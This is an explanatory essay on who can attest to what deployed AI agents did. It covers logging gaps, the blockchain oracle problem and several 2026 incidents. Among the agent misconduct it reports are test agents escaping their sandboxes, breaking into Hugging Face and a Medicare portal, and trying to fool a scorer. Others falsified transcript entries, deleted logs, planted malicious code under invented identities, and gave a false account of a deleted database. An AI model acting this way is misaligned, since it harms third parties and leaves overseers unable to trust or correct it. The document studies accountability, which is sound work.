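# Who attests to what a deployed AI agent actually did in the world

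## What does it mean to attest to what an AI agent did?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending messages, running code or making payments. An attestation is a statement by an identifiable party that something happened, made so that others can rely on it. Bank statements, notaries' certificates and incident reports to a regulator are attestations. When an agent's action leads to a complaint or a lawsuit, the people who have to judge it were almost never present, so they work from attestations. The main one usually comes from the company that deployed the agent. How much they can learn from that attestation depends on who wrote the record behind it and whether anyone else recorded the same event.

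### Agents and the companies around them

The core of an agent is a language model, which produces only text. A surrounding program, which *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness, carries out the actions. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text, and this repeats until the task ends. The same program also writes the transcript, a step-by-step record of the run that includes the tool calls and sometimes the model's written reasoning.

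Definitions of "agent" vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 prominent products as of the end of 2025 and counted a system as an agent if it worked with little human oversight, pursued a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, could change things in its environment, and could handle vague instructions across different tasks. The last condition is stricter than oversight requires, because it would exclude a bot that only handles refunds even though that bot moves money.

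The same three parties are involved with any agent. The developer is the organisation that trains the model. The operator is the organisation that puts the agent to work (EU law calls it the deployer). The counterparty is whoever or whatever the agent deals with, such as a website, a bank, a government portal or a customer.

One company can be both developer and operator, but nearly all the agents in the index run on one of three model families, GPT, Claude or Gemini, so most operators use another company's model. The operator's role can also be split between companies. HubSpot, a business-software company, sells Breeze, a tool that other businesses use to build agents on OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot cannot foresee every way its customers will use the tool, and that the customers cannot inspect how the model behaves. As a result, neither can give a full account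 of what an agent did.

A regulator has less information about what an agent did, because it is not a party to the action and has no connection to the systems where the action took place. Testing agents before release helps, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some failures may appear only in real use, so somebody has to report them.

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, from 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. But Zhao (2026) observes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the logging article does not specify which records would settle a given claim about an agent, or who should write them.

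### The oracle problem

Blockchain engineers ran into a purer form of this difficulty fifteen years ago. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share, each checking every new entry against the same rules. A smart contract is a program on that ledger that moves money when its conditions are met. According to ethereum.org's page *Oracles*, a contract can check whether an account's owner signed a transaction and whether the account has enough funds, since the ledger holds both answers. It cannot look up an exchange rate, because thousands of computers have to run the same contract and get the same result, and two of them may get different rates if they fetch them a moment apart.

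In the wiki page *Contract*, the early Bitcoin developer Mike Hearn imagines an old man who wants his grandson to inherit some coins on the boy's eighteenth birthday or on the old man's death, whichever comes first. Bitcoin can handle the birthday, because a transaction can carry a date before which the network will not accept it. It can't detect the death, because "Bitcoin nodes cannot measure arbitrary conditions". Hearn therefore proposed using an oracle, a server that signs a transaction when a stated condition is true.

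The old man locks the coins so that spending them requires signatures from both the grandson and the oracle. He includes in the lock a short fingerprint of the condition, "this man, born on this date, has died". When the grandson applies, the oracle checks that the condition he submits matches the fingerprint, finds out whether the man is dead by whatever means it has, and signs or refuses. The network then verifies the two signatures without receiving any information about the old man.

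Hearn added the idea on 25 July 2011, according to *From Reality Keys to Oraclize* (Caldarelli, 2023), which draws on interviews with several of the people involved. Another early developer, Gavin Andresen, half-seriously called the use of outside data "cheating". The first working oracle, Reality Keys, opened in 2014, and its own team initially looked up the answers and published them. Encyclopedia.pub credits a Reddit user, Dalovindj, with coining the name "The Oracle Problem" some time before Ethereum, the main smart-contract blockchain, went live.

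Stated generally, an oracle is a source that reports facts about the outside world to a system that cannot observe them itself. The oracle problem is that such a system can check who made a report but not, from the report alone, whether it is true. (Software testers use the same phrase for a different puzzle, how to decide whether a program's output is correct; *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) uses it that way.)

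Better cryptography has not removed the problem. A service called Oraclize supplied proofs that its data had arrived unaltered from a known source. Caldarelli (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, argues that such proofs cannot show that the data were true to begin with, and he calls the problem epistemological rather than purely technical. He gives a university diploma as a tolerable case, since MIT's signature on a digital certificate shows that MIT issued it, and people accept the contents because they trust MIT. A signature gives much less reason to believe the contents when the reporter has no such reputation or has a financial stake in the answer. Manipulated oracles have cost users of blockchain finance billions of dollars.

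### How far the comparison carries

*Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019) attributes this difficulty to digital systems in general, not just blockchains. For example, a ledger can record the payment for a parcel, but nothing in it shows whether anyone shipped the parcel. A regulator with a signed agent log has much the same problem, because the log alone doesn't show what happened outside the system.

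Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, applies the idea directly to AI agents. Under this proposal, an agent must collect signed statements from separate sources before doing something irreversible. To prescribe a controlled drug, for example, it would need statements from the patient's records, a drug-interaction service, and the licensing authority. A central hub checks the signatures and only then allows the action. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that the hub can verify that a source signed a statement, but not that the statement is true. The design also assumes that the sources are independent and that their signing keys are kept safe.

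A regulator can seek outside evidence that is unavailable to a contract. It can demand documents, question employees or write to a bank, provided it has the legal power, the staff and some reason to suspect that there is something to find.

The regulator is in a worse position than the contract on that last condition. A contract requests data from its oracle and makes no payment until it gets an answer, so a missing answer is obvious. A regulator that receives no report can't tell whether there was nothing to report or something was concealed. It also gets less help from bystanders. As Encyclopedia.pub notes, anyone can check an oracle's exchange rate against published prices, while other facts are hard for the parties to verify. Most of what agents do is hard to verify because only a few people or systems encounter a given action.

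Hearn's oracle had no stake in the old man's death, but an operator reporting on its own agent is reporting on itself. The basic defect of current practice, according to Figuera's *Notarized Agents* (2026), is that the party whose activity is logged also produces the log. Omission is therefore probably a bigger worry for oversight than outright lying, and the blockchain literature is less help with it because it mostly concerns false answers.

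### A refund, from the act to the regulator's desk

Suppose an online shoe shop has an agent that answers customers and can issue refunds through the shop's payment provider. The shop requires a person to approve any refund above €100. One Monday the agent issues four refunds, of €20, €35, €50 and €400. Nobody approves the €400 refund, and the shop's log shows only the other three. Some months later a consumer authority asks the shop for its records of that day.

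The shop is fictional. So is its closest published parallel, a teaching case in which Zhao gives an auditor a signed agent log showing three outgoing emails and a mail gateway's log showing four. Six steps separate the agent's act from the official who reads about it, and something can go wrong at each.

1. Act. The agent calls the payment provider's refund function. There is no record to falsify yet, but an agent can act through a route that no log covers, or without the counterparty knowing that it is dealing with an AI. For 21 of the 30 agents in their index, Staufer and colleagues found no documented default practice of disclosing this, and six openly imitate ordinary human web traffic.

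2. Observation. Some system registers the act: the harness, the developer's servers, the payment provider. The operator decides what its own software watches, and can omit things simply by not looking. Twelve of the 30 agents gave users no monitoring of usage, or only a notice when they hit a usage limit. Observations can also be mistaken, as when a tool returns "success" for a refund that the bank later rejects.

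3. Recording. Whoever writes the record can leave an entry out, change one or invent one. In all sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited, the harness was the only writer. Nobody needs to intend any harm. In their sandbox tests, a widely used coding harness called SWE-agent refused any reply in which the model made several tool calls at once, and saved neither the reply nor its own refusal. For this or one other reason, 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model left records that lacked calls the model had made. Every such record looked orderly.

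4. Selection. The operator chooses which records to keep, for how long, and which to hand over. An employee might export Monday's completed refunds and leave out the failed attempts, or delete the day altogether. Accidents count too. In another part of Zhao's case, a storage migration destroys an hour of approval records, and the auditor can no longer decide whether one email broke the firm's policy.

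5. Transmission. Someone sends the file. Anyone who holds it on the way, including the operator's staff, a software vendor or a law firm, can alter it, delay it or fail to pass it on. Signatures are some help here, at least against alteration by people who do not hold the signing key.

6. Reading. Officials, auditors or their software can overlook an entry, misread it or summarise it away. When Dai and colleagues gave human annotators records with one careful alteration each, the majority verdict caught 37% of them, and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. A registry editor who condenses a long report into a database entry is also writing a new record, with the same opportunities for error as the harness had.

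The shop controls most of what happens in steps two to five. The authority can supervise only the sixth directly.

### Four properties of a good record

When a company calls its logs "reliable", it could mean any of four things. Truthfulness means that a record was correct when a person or program wrote it. Integrity means that nobody has changed it since. Completeness means that nothing relevant is missing. Attribution means that the record links an action to the agent that took it and to the organisation responsible. People often confuse these properties, but a log can have any one of them without the other three.

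Suppose the software wrote every entry correctly, but under a login that the agent shares with two employees, and a manager later deleted the €400 line. The log is now missing a refund, and nobody can tell from the shared login who issued the other three.

Suppose a cryptographic seal confirms that nobody has changed the log since Monday. If the software wrote €5 instead of €50, never recorded the fourth refund and used the shared login throughout, the log is intact but still inaccurate, incomplete and little help in identifying who acted. Tamper-evident logs usually have this limitation. They let a checker detect later changes, though they don't prevent them, and they don't establish that the original entries were correct.

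A record can also be complete but fail in the other ways. It might list all four refunds but show wrong amounts, dates that somebody has since edited, and that same login. Attribution can also hold alone. Suppose each entry carries a credential number that the payment provider issued to this shop's agent and no other. An investigator could then tie every listed refund to the agent, even if one entry gave a false amount, another had been edited later, and the fourth refund was missing.

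Financial auditors have long used part of this distinction. Zhao follows an international auditing standard in separating occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the record includes every event that happened).

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) instead list five conditions for a defensible audit, and likewise argue that each can fail while the others hold. Two of their points refine the scheme above. First, a log can record an action without enough detail to reconstruct it, as when it notes a database query but omits its contents. Second, attribution is often a chain, from the user to the agent to an add-on to a tool to an outside service, so a log that names only the last link doesn't settle who is responsible.

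Nian and colleagues treat integrity as the foundation of the other four, and grade it from no protection up to signed entries. The scale measures how well entries are protected from changes after they are written, so an entry that was false from the start could still earn the top grade.

### Who could testify to the fourth refund

Five sources might hold some trace of what happened on Monday. The table covers the case where the shop's software saved no record of the fourth refund, so the refund is missing from both its transcript and its runtime log (the software's running list of executed tool calls).

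| Source | What it would show | What it would not show | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's transcript | Three refunds, with the customers' messages, the tool calls and perhaps the model's reasoning | The fourth refund; whether any money arrived | The shop |
| The operator's runtime log | Three refund calls, with times and results | The fourth refund; the reasons for any of them; anything done outside this software | The shop |
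| The developer's API log | Four requests for a refund in the model's output | Whether the shop's software carried them out | The developer |
| The payment provider | Four refunds from the shop's account, with amounts and times | Whether the agent or an employee issued them, and why | The provider |
| The customers | One refund each, on a bank statement | The other customers' refunds; often, whether an AI was involved | Each customer |

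Only the bottom three rows reveal the €400, and the shop controls none of them. They do not all prove the same thing, though.

The developer can keep an API log because a rented model runs on the developer's servers, which receive every prompt and generate every response. The log is good evidence of what the model requested. In one set of test runs by Dai and colleagues, the model provider's stored copy of every call matched, byte for byte, a ledger that the researchers had kept outside the harness. The log is weaker evidence of what happened next, because the developer learns the result of a tool call only when the harness sends it back as text, so the log records only what the operator reported.

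By contrast, the payment provider's records establish that €400 left the shop's account, but not that the agent sent it. Zhao finds three possible explanations for the same gap in the case of the fourth email: the agent acted outside its logged path, the log lost an entry, or a person used the same account. Zhao's verdict on that email is "undecidable" until another record identifies the sender. For the refund, the developer's log could help identify the sender. If it showed the model requesting a €400 refund seconds before the provider recorded one to the same customer, it would be unlikely that an employee had sent the money.

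The customers are the weakest source in practice, mostly because of their motives. They will complain if they don't get a refund, but probably not if they get €400 too easily.

Zhao proves that even a cleverer auditor could not reliably verify the shop's claims from its log alone, under a simple model in which the audited party may omit actions from its records but never invents them. Suppose the shop claims that a person approved every refund above €100, and consider two versions of Monday. In one, the agent issued three small refunds, and the claim is true. In the other, it also issued the €400 refund without approval, and the log omits it, so the claim is false. The log is the same in both versions. Any rule that uses only the log must therefore give both the same verdict, and because "true" and "false" would each be wrong for one version, the only sound verdict is "undecidable".

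Outside records help, but they can refute the shop's claim more easily than they can confirm it. One €400 refund in the payment provider's records, together with a complete list of approvals that does not contain it, is enough to refute the claim. Confirming it requires a record, outside the shop's control, that would have captured any refund the agent could have issued. The payment provider's ledger meets that requirement only if every refund goes through it, which is not the case if the agent can also give store credit.

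### When a witness is missing

The table describes a favourable case, with a rented model and an outside company handling the money. Many deployments have fewer witnesses.

The developer has no log if the shop downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, and runs it on its own machines. The developer never receives the prompts or responses, so nobody outside the shop has a record of the commands the model generated.

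A rented model may not leave a lasting record either. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company keeps monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. These logs may contain prompts, responses and the output of classifiers (programs that flag likely misuse). According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company also deletes API data within 30 days, except where it has a legal duty to keep the data or needs it to enforce its usage policy. An authority that writes to the shop some months after that Monday would normally be too late to get these records.

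Some operators have contracts under which the developer keeps nothing. Such contracts can have good reasons, like protecting customers' medical or financial details, but they also remove a source of evidence about what an agent did. Under what the industry calls zero data retention, OpenAI does not retain prompts or responses once it has processed a request, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers under its own zero data retention agreements, and may store content when it needs to comply with the law or combat misuse. An ordinary-looking refund would probably not trigger a misuse classifier, so the remaining data would not help explain the missing €400.

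Developers' data retention terms shifted during 2026. Anthropic had introduced a 30-day retention rule for business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). On 19 August OpenAI previewed a system meant to detect misuse across related interactions without retaining customer content. Two weeks later Anthropic was retreating from its rule after businesses complained, with zero-retention protections to follow "eventually", according to Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026). Commercial pressure is pushing developers to know less about what their customers' agents did.

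Some agents also act without a counterparty. The Breeze agents that HubSpot's customers build work mainly on internal databases and company tools. Staufer and colleagues count this as a safety advantage because it limits the harm the agents can do outside the company, but it also means that no bank or website has its own record of what they did. If an agent runs on a downloaded model and deletes entries from its operator's own customer database, the operator is the only witness.

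## Who found out first when agents misbehaved in 2026?

The organisations involved in three incidents in the summer of 2026 published enough to show who noticed a misbehaving agent, which record they noticed it in, and how long anyone else took to find out. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A few weeks earlier, another OpenAI agent had got into non-public parts of an Australian government site for Medicare statistics. In late July, agents being tested at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates new models, tried to plant malicious code in other people's software.

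All of these agents were running in tests or internal research, not in products used by customers. That should have made them easier to catch than most, because the organisations running them kept transcripts and had security teams.

### An intruder with no name

OpenAI's tests used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to find and exploit software flaws. The test environment had no direct internet access, but according to OpenAI's 26 August technical report, agents reached the public internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its users.

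Hugging Face detected the intruder through its own telemetry, the activity records that its machines keep automatically. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) explains that a language model sorts these signals for the security team, and that several of them together exposed the break-in.

The intrusion could have been detected sooner. Several security tools raised signals during the attack, but nobody put them together or rated them as serious enough, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the consultancy noze of the fuller account that Hugging Face released later in July. The last recorded action came on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access and a little over two days after the first break-in.

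On 16 July Hugging Face could describe the attack quite well but did not know who was behind it. It had worked out that an autonomous system of agents was responsible, but not which model powered them, or even whether that model was rented or open-weight. It had already gone to law enforcement, and The Decoder reports that it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI recognised its own agents.

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, partly from logs outside its own platform. According to the company's explanation, quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents had used someone else's machine as their base. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine and then matched them against its own. If the agents had left less behind there, Hugging Face's account would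 have been much less complete.

Hugging Face also had trouble reading the logs. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. The agents had disguised much of their traffic. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen credentials that Hugging Face found after deciphering the logs.

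### What OpenAI had already seen

OpenAI's staff and monitoring tools had picked up signs of trouble weeks before any of this. Its technical report lists three occasions:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, on which agents left notes for one another on an internal file server. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
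- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and to the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after agents had overloaded the file server and knocked it out, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day.

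So OpenAI had evidence that its agents were getting past their restrictions more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face, but no one had put that evidence together. The report acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at the time, or did not see why it mattered, and that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says the company "missed and failed to act on" several warnings.

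OpenAI's August report also describes an episode from three months earlier, which Hugging Face's reconstruction doesn't cover because it starts on 9 July. On 26 May, agents in a different research workload used leaked credentials of Hugging Face users to create a repository and a small relay program on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July attack.

### Three versions of how OpenAI made the connection

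OpenAI told the story of its own discovery three times, and the story changed as it became more detailed.

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the break-in at Hugging Face, then said that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". A reader would naturally conclude that OpenAI had caught its agents attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI also credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems, and said Hugging Face was already investigating when the two teams got in touch.

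OpenAI's researchers gave the second version in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. They said they had not connected their tests with the breach until they contacted Hugging Face about some exposed credentials, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison drew up a timeline from a video of the talk in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). By his account, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them.

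The technical report of 26 August gives the fullest timeline. On 17 July, after learning of Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. By then, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, but nobody connected the two attacks.

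On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and wrote to Hugging Face again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and that its investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident the next day.

These versions can be reconciled, but the first presents OpenAI too favorably. Its security team discovered the attack on OpenAI internally, but identified the attack on Hugging Face by comparing its findings with Hugging Face's. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also reads the technical report as an admission that OpenAI did not know of the breach until a week afterwards. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone on 19 July,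 it is unclear what would have prompted anyone there to look.

It is also a little odd that Hugging Face did not find out first, since it had the name of an OpenAI server in its files. It may have found the name only after 16 July, or the name may not have stood out because OpenAI was a customer.

No outsider has checked this sequence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) expressly excludes OpenAI's own investigation, and METR did not try to confirm the claims in the technical report or the conference talk. Hugging Face's timeline helps somewhat as a second source, but it is not fully independent because OpenAI contributed to it.

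### What the victim saw and what the developer saw

Hugging Face had strong evidence of what happened to its own systems, but weaker evidence of who was acting and why. It could establish that the only customer content the intruder reached was five datasets that seemed to contain test material. In its timeline, Hugging Face refers throughout to "the agent" and infers that this agent wanted to steal the solutions to its test. OpenAI gave the same motive on 21 July.

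METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They counted roughly 700 agents in the attack. They concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them.

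Hugging Face could not have determined the agents' motive from its logs, because the evidence was in the agents' reasoning and their messages to each other, which OpenAI held. But OpenAI's records also have gaps. METR notes that its datasets missed a small fraction of the relevant activity, and some agents had altered parts of their own transcripts.

Other people affected by the attack depended on OpenAI to tell them. In an update on 28 July, the company said its models had used leaked credentials in the attack to get into four accounts on four other services, and that it would notify the services' owners directly. State attorneys general got involved later. Alabama's sent OpenAI a subpoena in the last week of August, according to Axios, and others asked the company to preserve documents.

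### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed its earlier training and evaluation runs and found the Australian case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of what happened next, using nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The times below are Australian.

- **19 June, around 4 to 5am** (still 18 June in the United States). An internal OpenAI agent, working on a question about medical spending, tries and fails to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then turns to the Medicare statistics portal and gets in.
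- **12 August.** By this date OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally.
- **10 September, 2.42am.** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address where members of the public can report security flaws.
- **11 September, 2.12pm.** The agency's security team finds the email in its daily check of that inbox.
- **15 September.** The team confirms that the vulnerability is real.
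- **19 September.** Nine days after the email, the news has reached the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute.
- **23 September.** The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, speaks about the breach in public.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relies largely on the Guardian's reporting, Services Australia notified the country's signals intelligence agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for more details on 22 September, twelve days after the email.

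For about eight of the twelve weeks between the breach and the email, nobody knew about the breach. OpenAI had the record all along, but it was one among what the company called "billions" of runs, and no one had a reason to read it. OpenAI then knew for four weeks before Australia did. According to Bot Mutiny, the company said it wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

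Australia then lost more time through its own handling of the report. The email described reasonably clearly a foreign company's AI getting into a government server, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. But it arrived in an inbox for tips from strangers, and for several days staff treated it as one more possible vulnerability to verify. A report is of limited use if the people who receive it aren't expecting one and have no instructions about whom to tell.

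The government and OpenAI also give different accounts of what the agent did. The government's account comes from Albanese's remarks, covered in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). *Government of Australia*, a page in the public AI Incident Database, records what officials said about writing to the server. OpenAI's account is the text of its email.

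| | Australian government | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent got in | It found a way around blocks that had repeatedly refused its requests | It made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface, with no account or password |
| What it read | Public and non-public files | Portions of internal program files and settings, and a list of files |
| What it wrote | Files, to an internal server | One "small test file", which it then read back |

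In the last row, "files" sounds like more than one "small test file", and "an internal server" sounds more serious than "the server". The two accounts could still describe the same act, with each side choosing the words that suited it. The agent's log and the server's own log should together settle how many files there were, but Martin reported that neither party had released the agent's logs as of 25 September.

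Without the logs, outsiders had to rely on other evidence. Recorded Future News examined archived copies of the portal and found that the site's own code directed visitors to an access point that required no login. The agent may therefore have needed no workaround, and Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense. That is a reasonable doubt about the government's account of how the agent got in. The open access point does less to explain OpenAI's account, in which the agent made a server execute instructions and store a new file, because that goes well beyond opening an unprotected page.

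### The UK institute's own tests

AISI found its incident much faster. Its staff ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. They had deliberately left the internet connection open and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the unsanctioned behaviour took place between 25 and 28 July.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the activity of the agent on that machine within minutes, and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

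AISI found the rest in the transcripts. Over the following hours and days, it reviewed all 122 runs with software and by hand, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

Some outsiders had noticed that something was wrong, possibly before AISI did. A maintainer of the project refused the malicious change, and a member of the public who distrusted the code opened it in an isolated environment. But the agent had invented several identities to argue its case, and when somebody challenged the proposal in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. These people could see that the contributor and its supporters looked suspicious, but they could not tell that a British government test was behind them. AISI told GitHub before publishing its report, worked with the platform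 to notify the users the agent had approached, and contacted others who were affected.

AISI admits that its first warning came from monitoring that was not built to watch agents. OpenAI's alert of 19 July also came from a cybersecurity tool, which had detected odd network activity. Both organisations had the agents' transcripts, which turned out to be the richest evidence, but read them closely only after these warnings.

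### First witnesses, records and delays

| Incident | The agents' status | First to notice | Record that gave it away | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Under test at OpenAI | Hugging Face, the victim | Its own security telemetry | About two days from the first break-in until it cut off access |
| Whose agents they were | Under test at OpenAI | OpenAI, with information from Hugging Face | Stolen credentials in the agents' outside storage, compared with the victim's findings | Nine days from the first break-in |
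| Medicare portal | Internal, in OpenAI's training or evaluation runs | OpenAI, the developer | Stored records of past runs | About eight weeks to notice, four more to tell the agency, nine more days to reach the Prime Minister's office |
| AISI's hacking exercise | Under test at AISI | AISI, the tester | General network monitoring | Up to three days |

No regulator was the first to notice any of these incidents. In the Australian case, the victim was part of a government but still learned of the breach from the developer. The victims were best placed to see harm to their own systems, but they could not tell whose agent had caused it unless the organisation running the agent came forward, as OpenAI and AISI both did.

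Three incidents are far too few to estimate how often victims find out before developers, and they are not a random sample, since we only know about incidents that someone noticed and published. Two of the three also came to light through a single detection. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face attack, so if Hugging Face's security team had missed the intruder, the Australian government might still not know about the breach. In the weeks after that attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. This seems to reflect companies starting to search for misbehavior more than agents suddenly starting to misbehave.

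Most of the known cases are also break-ins, which companies have spent decades building alarms to detect. None of those alarms would have detected the shoe shop's unapproved €400 refund.

Most operators also could not repeat what OpenAI did in August. OpenAI could search months of old runs because it had developed the model, run the agents and kept the records. A business with a zero-retention agreement and no transcripts of its own would have had nothing to search. The table covers only incidents that somebody eventually found, so its delays are probably shorter than the typical delay.

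## Can the agent's own transcript be trusted?

A transcript is the richest record of an agent's run. It often includes the model's written reasoning, so a reader can follow why the agent did something as well as what it did. For example, METR had an AI model read 100 agents' transcripts and classify their reasons for joining the attack on Hugging Face. By its count, 97 agents wanted access to the automated scorer or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions to their tasks or records of earlier runs. The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely.

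Hugging Face had many logs of its own but still wanted the agents' transcripts. *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI to release the transcripts, or traces. Delangue also told Fortune (2026) that constantly monitoring such records "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring".

Most of a transcript either comes from the agent or passes through machines the agent can affect. The model writes the reasoning, the tool requests and the closing summary. Many of the tools run on a computer the agent is working on, and an agent with enough control over that computer can influence their output. If the agent can also access the stored transcript, it can try to edit it afterwards.

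A false summary is therefore a different problem from an altered log. Anyone who holds an accurate log can catch a false statement the agent makes to its user, but if the log itself is wrong, the reader can't use it to check what the agent said.

### False accounts

One well-known false summary came from an agent in ordinary use. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, which sells AI coding tools. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database covering more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite a freeze on all changes. The agent then told Lemkin that the platform's rollback function, which restores an earlier state, would not work in this case, but he recovered the data anyway.

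Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. It is less clear whether the agent lied. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* attributes the claim that it lied to one user, and Lemkin thought the agent might not have known about the recovery options. Either way, a user who took its word would have given up on data that still existed. The agent also said that it had panicked when its queries came back empty, but nobody has offered independent evidence for this.

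Nothing in these reports suggests that the agent altered a log. Lemkin disproved the agent's statement by trying the recovery. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a registry entry that is partly AI-generated, still reports "permanent data loss". The source of that mistake is unclear. The entry also says that the agent fabricated data to cover up its error, which Fortune's account does not mention.

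Agents in more than one product have fabricated results. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 examined agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by fabricating results and actively trying to cover their tracks. The 44 also include incidents in which agents escaped from test environments or gave themselves extra permissions, so the figure is not a count of false records.

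### Falsified entries in the Hugging Face transcripts

During testing, OpenAI's agents went further and falsified parts of their own transcripts. Of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR and Redwood Research reviewed, at least 96, or just over 7%, contained deliberately falsified tool calls, where the command or result shown differed from what had happened. In one case, a command should have printed "REAL", but the transcript recorded "SPOOFTEST". In another, an agent issued a command that should have created a file and got back a false result, although no file had appeared. All the falsified calls that METR found were small tests like these and easy to spot.

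The true number is probably somewhat higher than 96, because the automated search behind that count missed several known cases, including one by the agent that founded the message board.

The agents were trying to fool the same automated scorer that had led them to Hugging Face. At least 20% of them expressed a clear interest in tampering, and the share was around half under looser criteria that also counted other ways of interfering with the scorer. Whenever the investigators saw an agent reasoning about changing its transcript, it meant to fool the scorer, never a person. This is mildly reassuring about the agents' aims, but an auditor reading the same transcript would still be misled by the false entry.

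The agents did not alter their written reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. They openly discussed the falsification there, and some expressed delight when a test worked. METR is not sure why they were so open, but raises the possibility that they had learned not to worry about a scorer reading their reasoning because OpenAI tries not to train its models on it. This openness probably made the false entries much easier to find. The transcripts also showed the agents' preparations, and the technique could not remove anything already recorded.

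Besides these failures of truthfulness, many agents also tried to tamper with the record, because their transcripts already contained evidence of cheating that they wanted to remove. They edited or deleted the log files they could reach, but this had no effect on the transcripts that the investigators read, which came from a separate logging system. The investigators found no successful change to earlier entries up to 13 July, the end of the period they examined. Agents got much deeper into OpenAI's systems over the following six days, so later edits remain possible.

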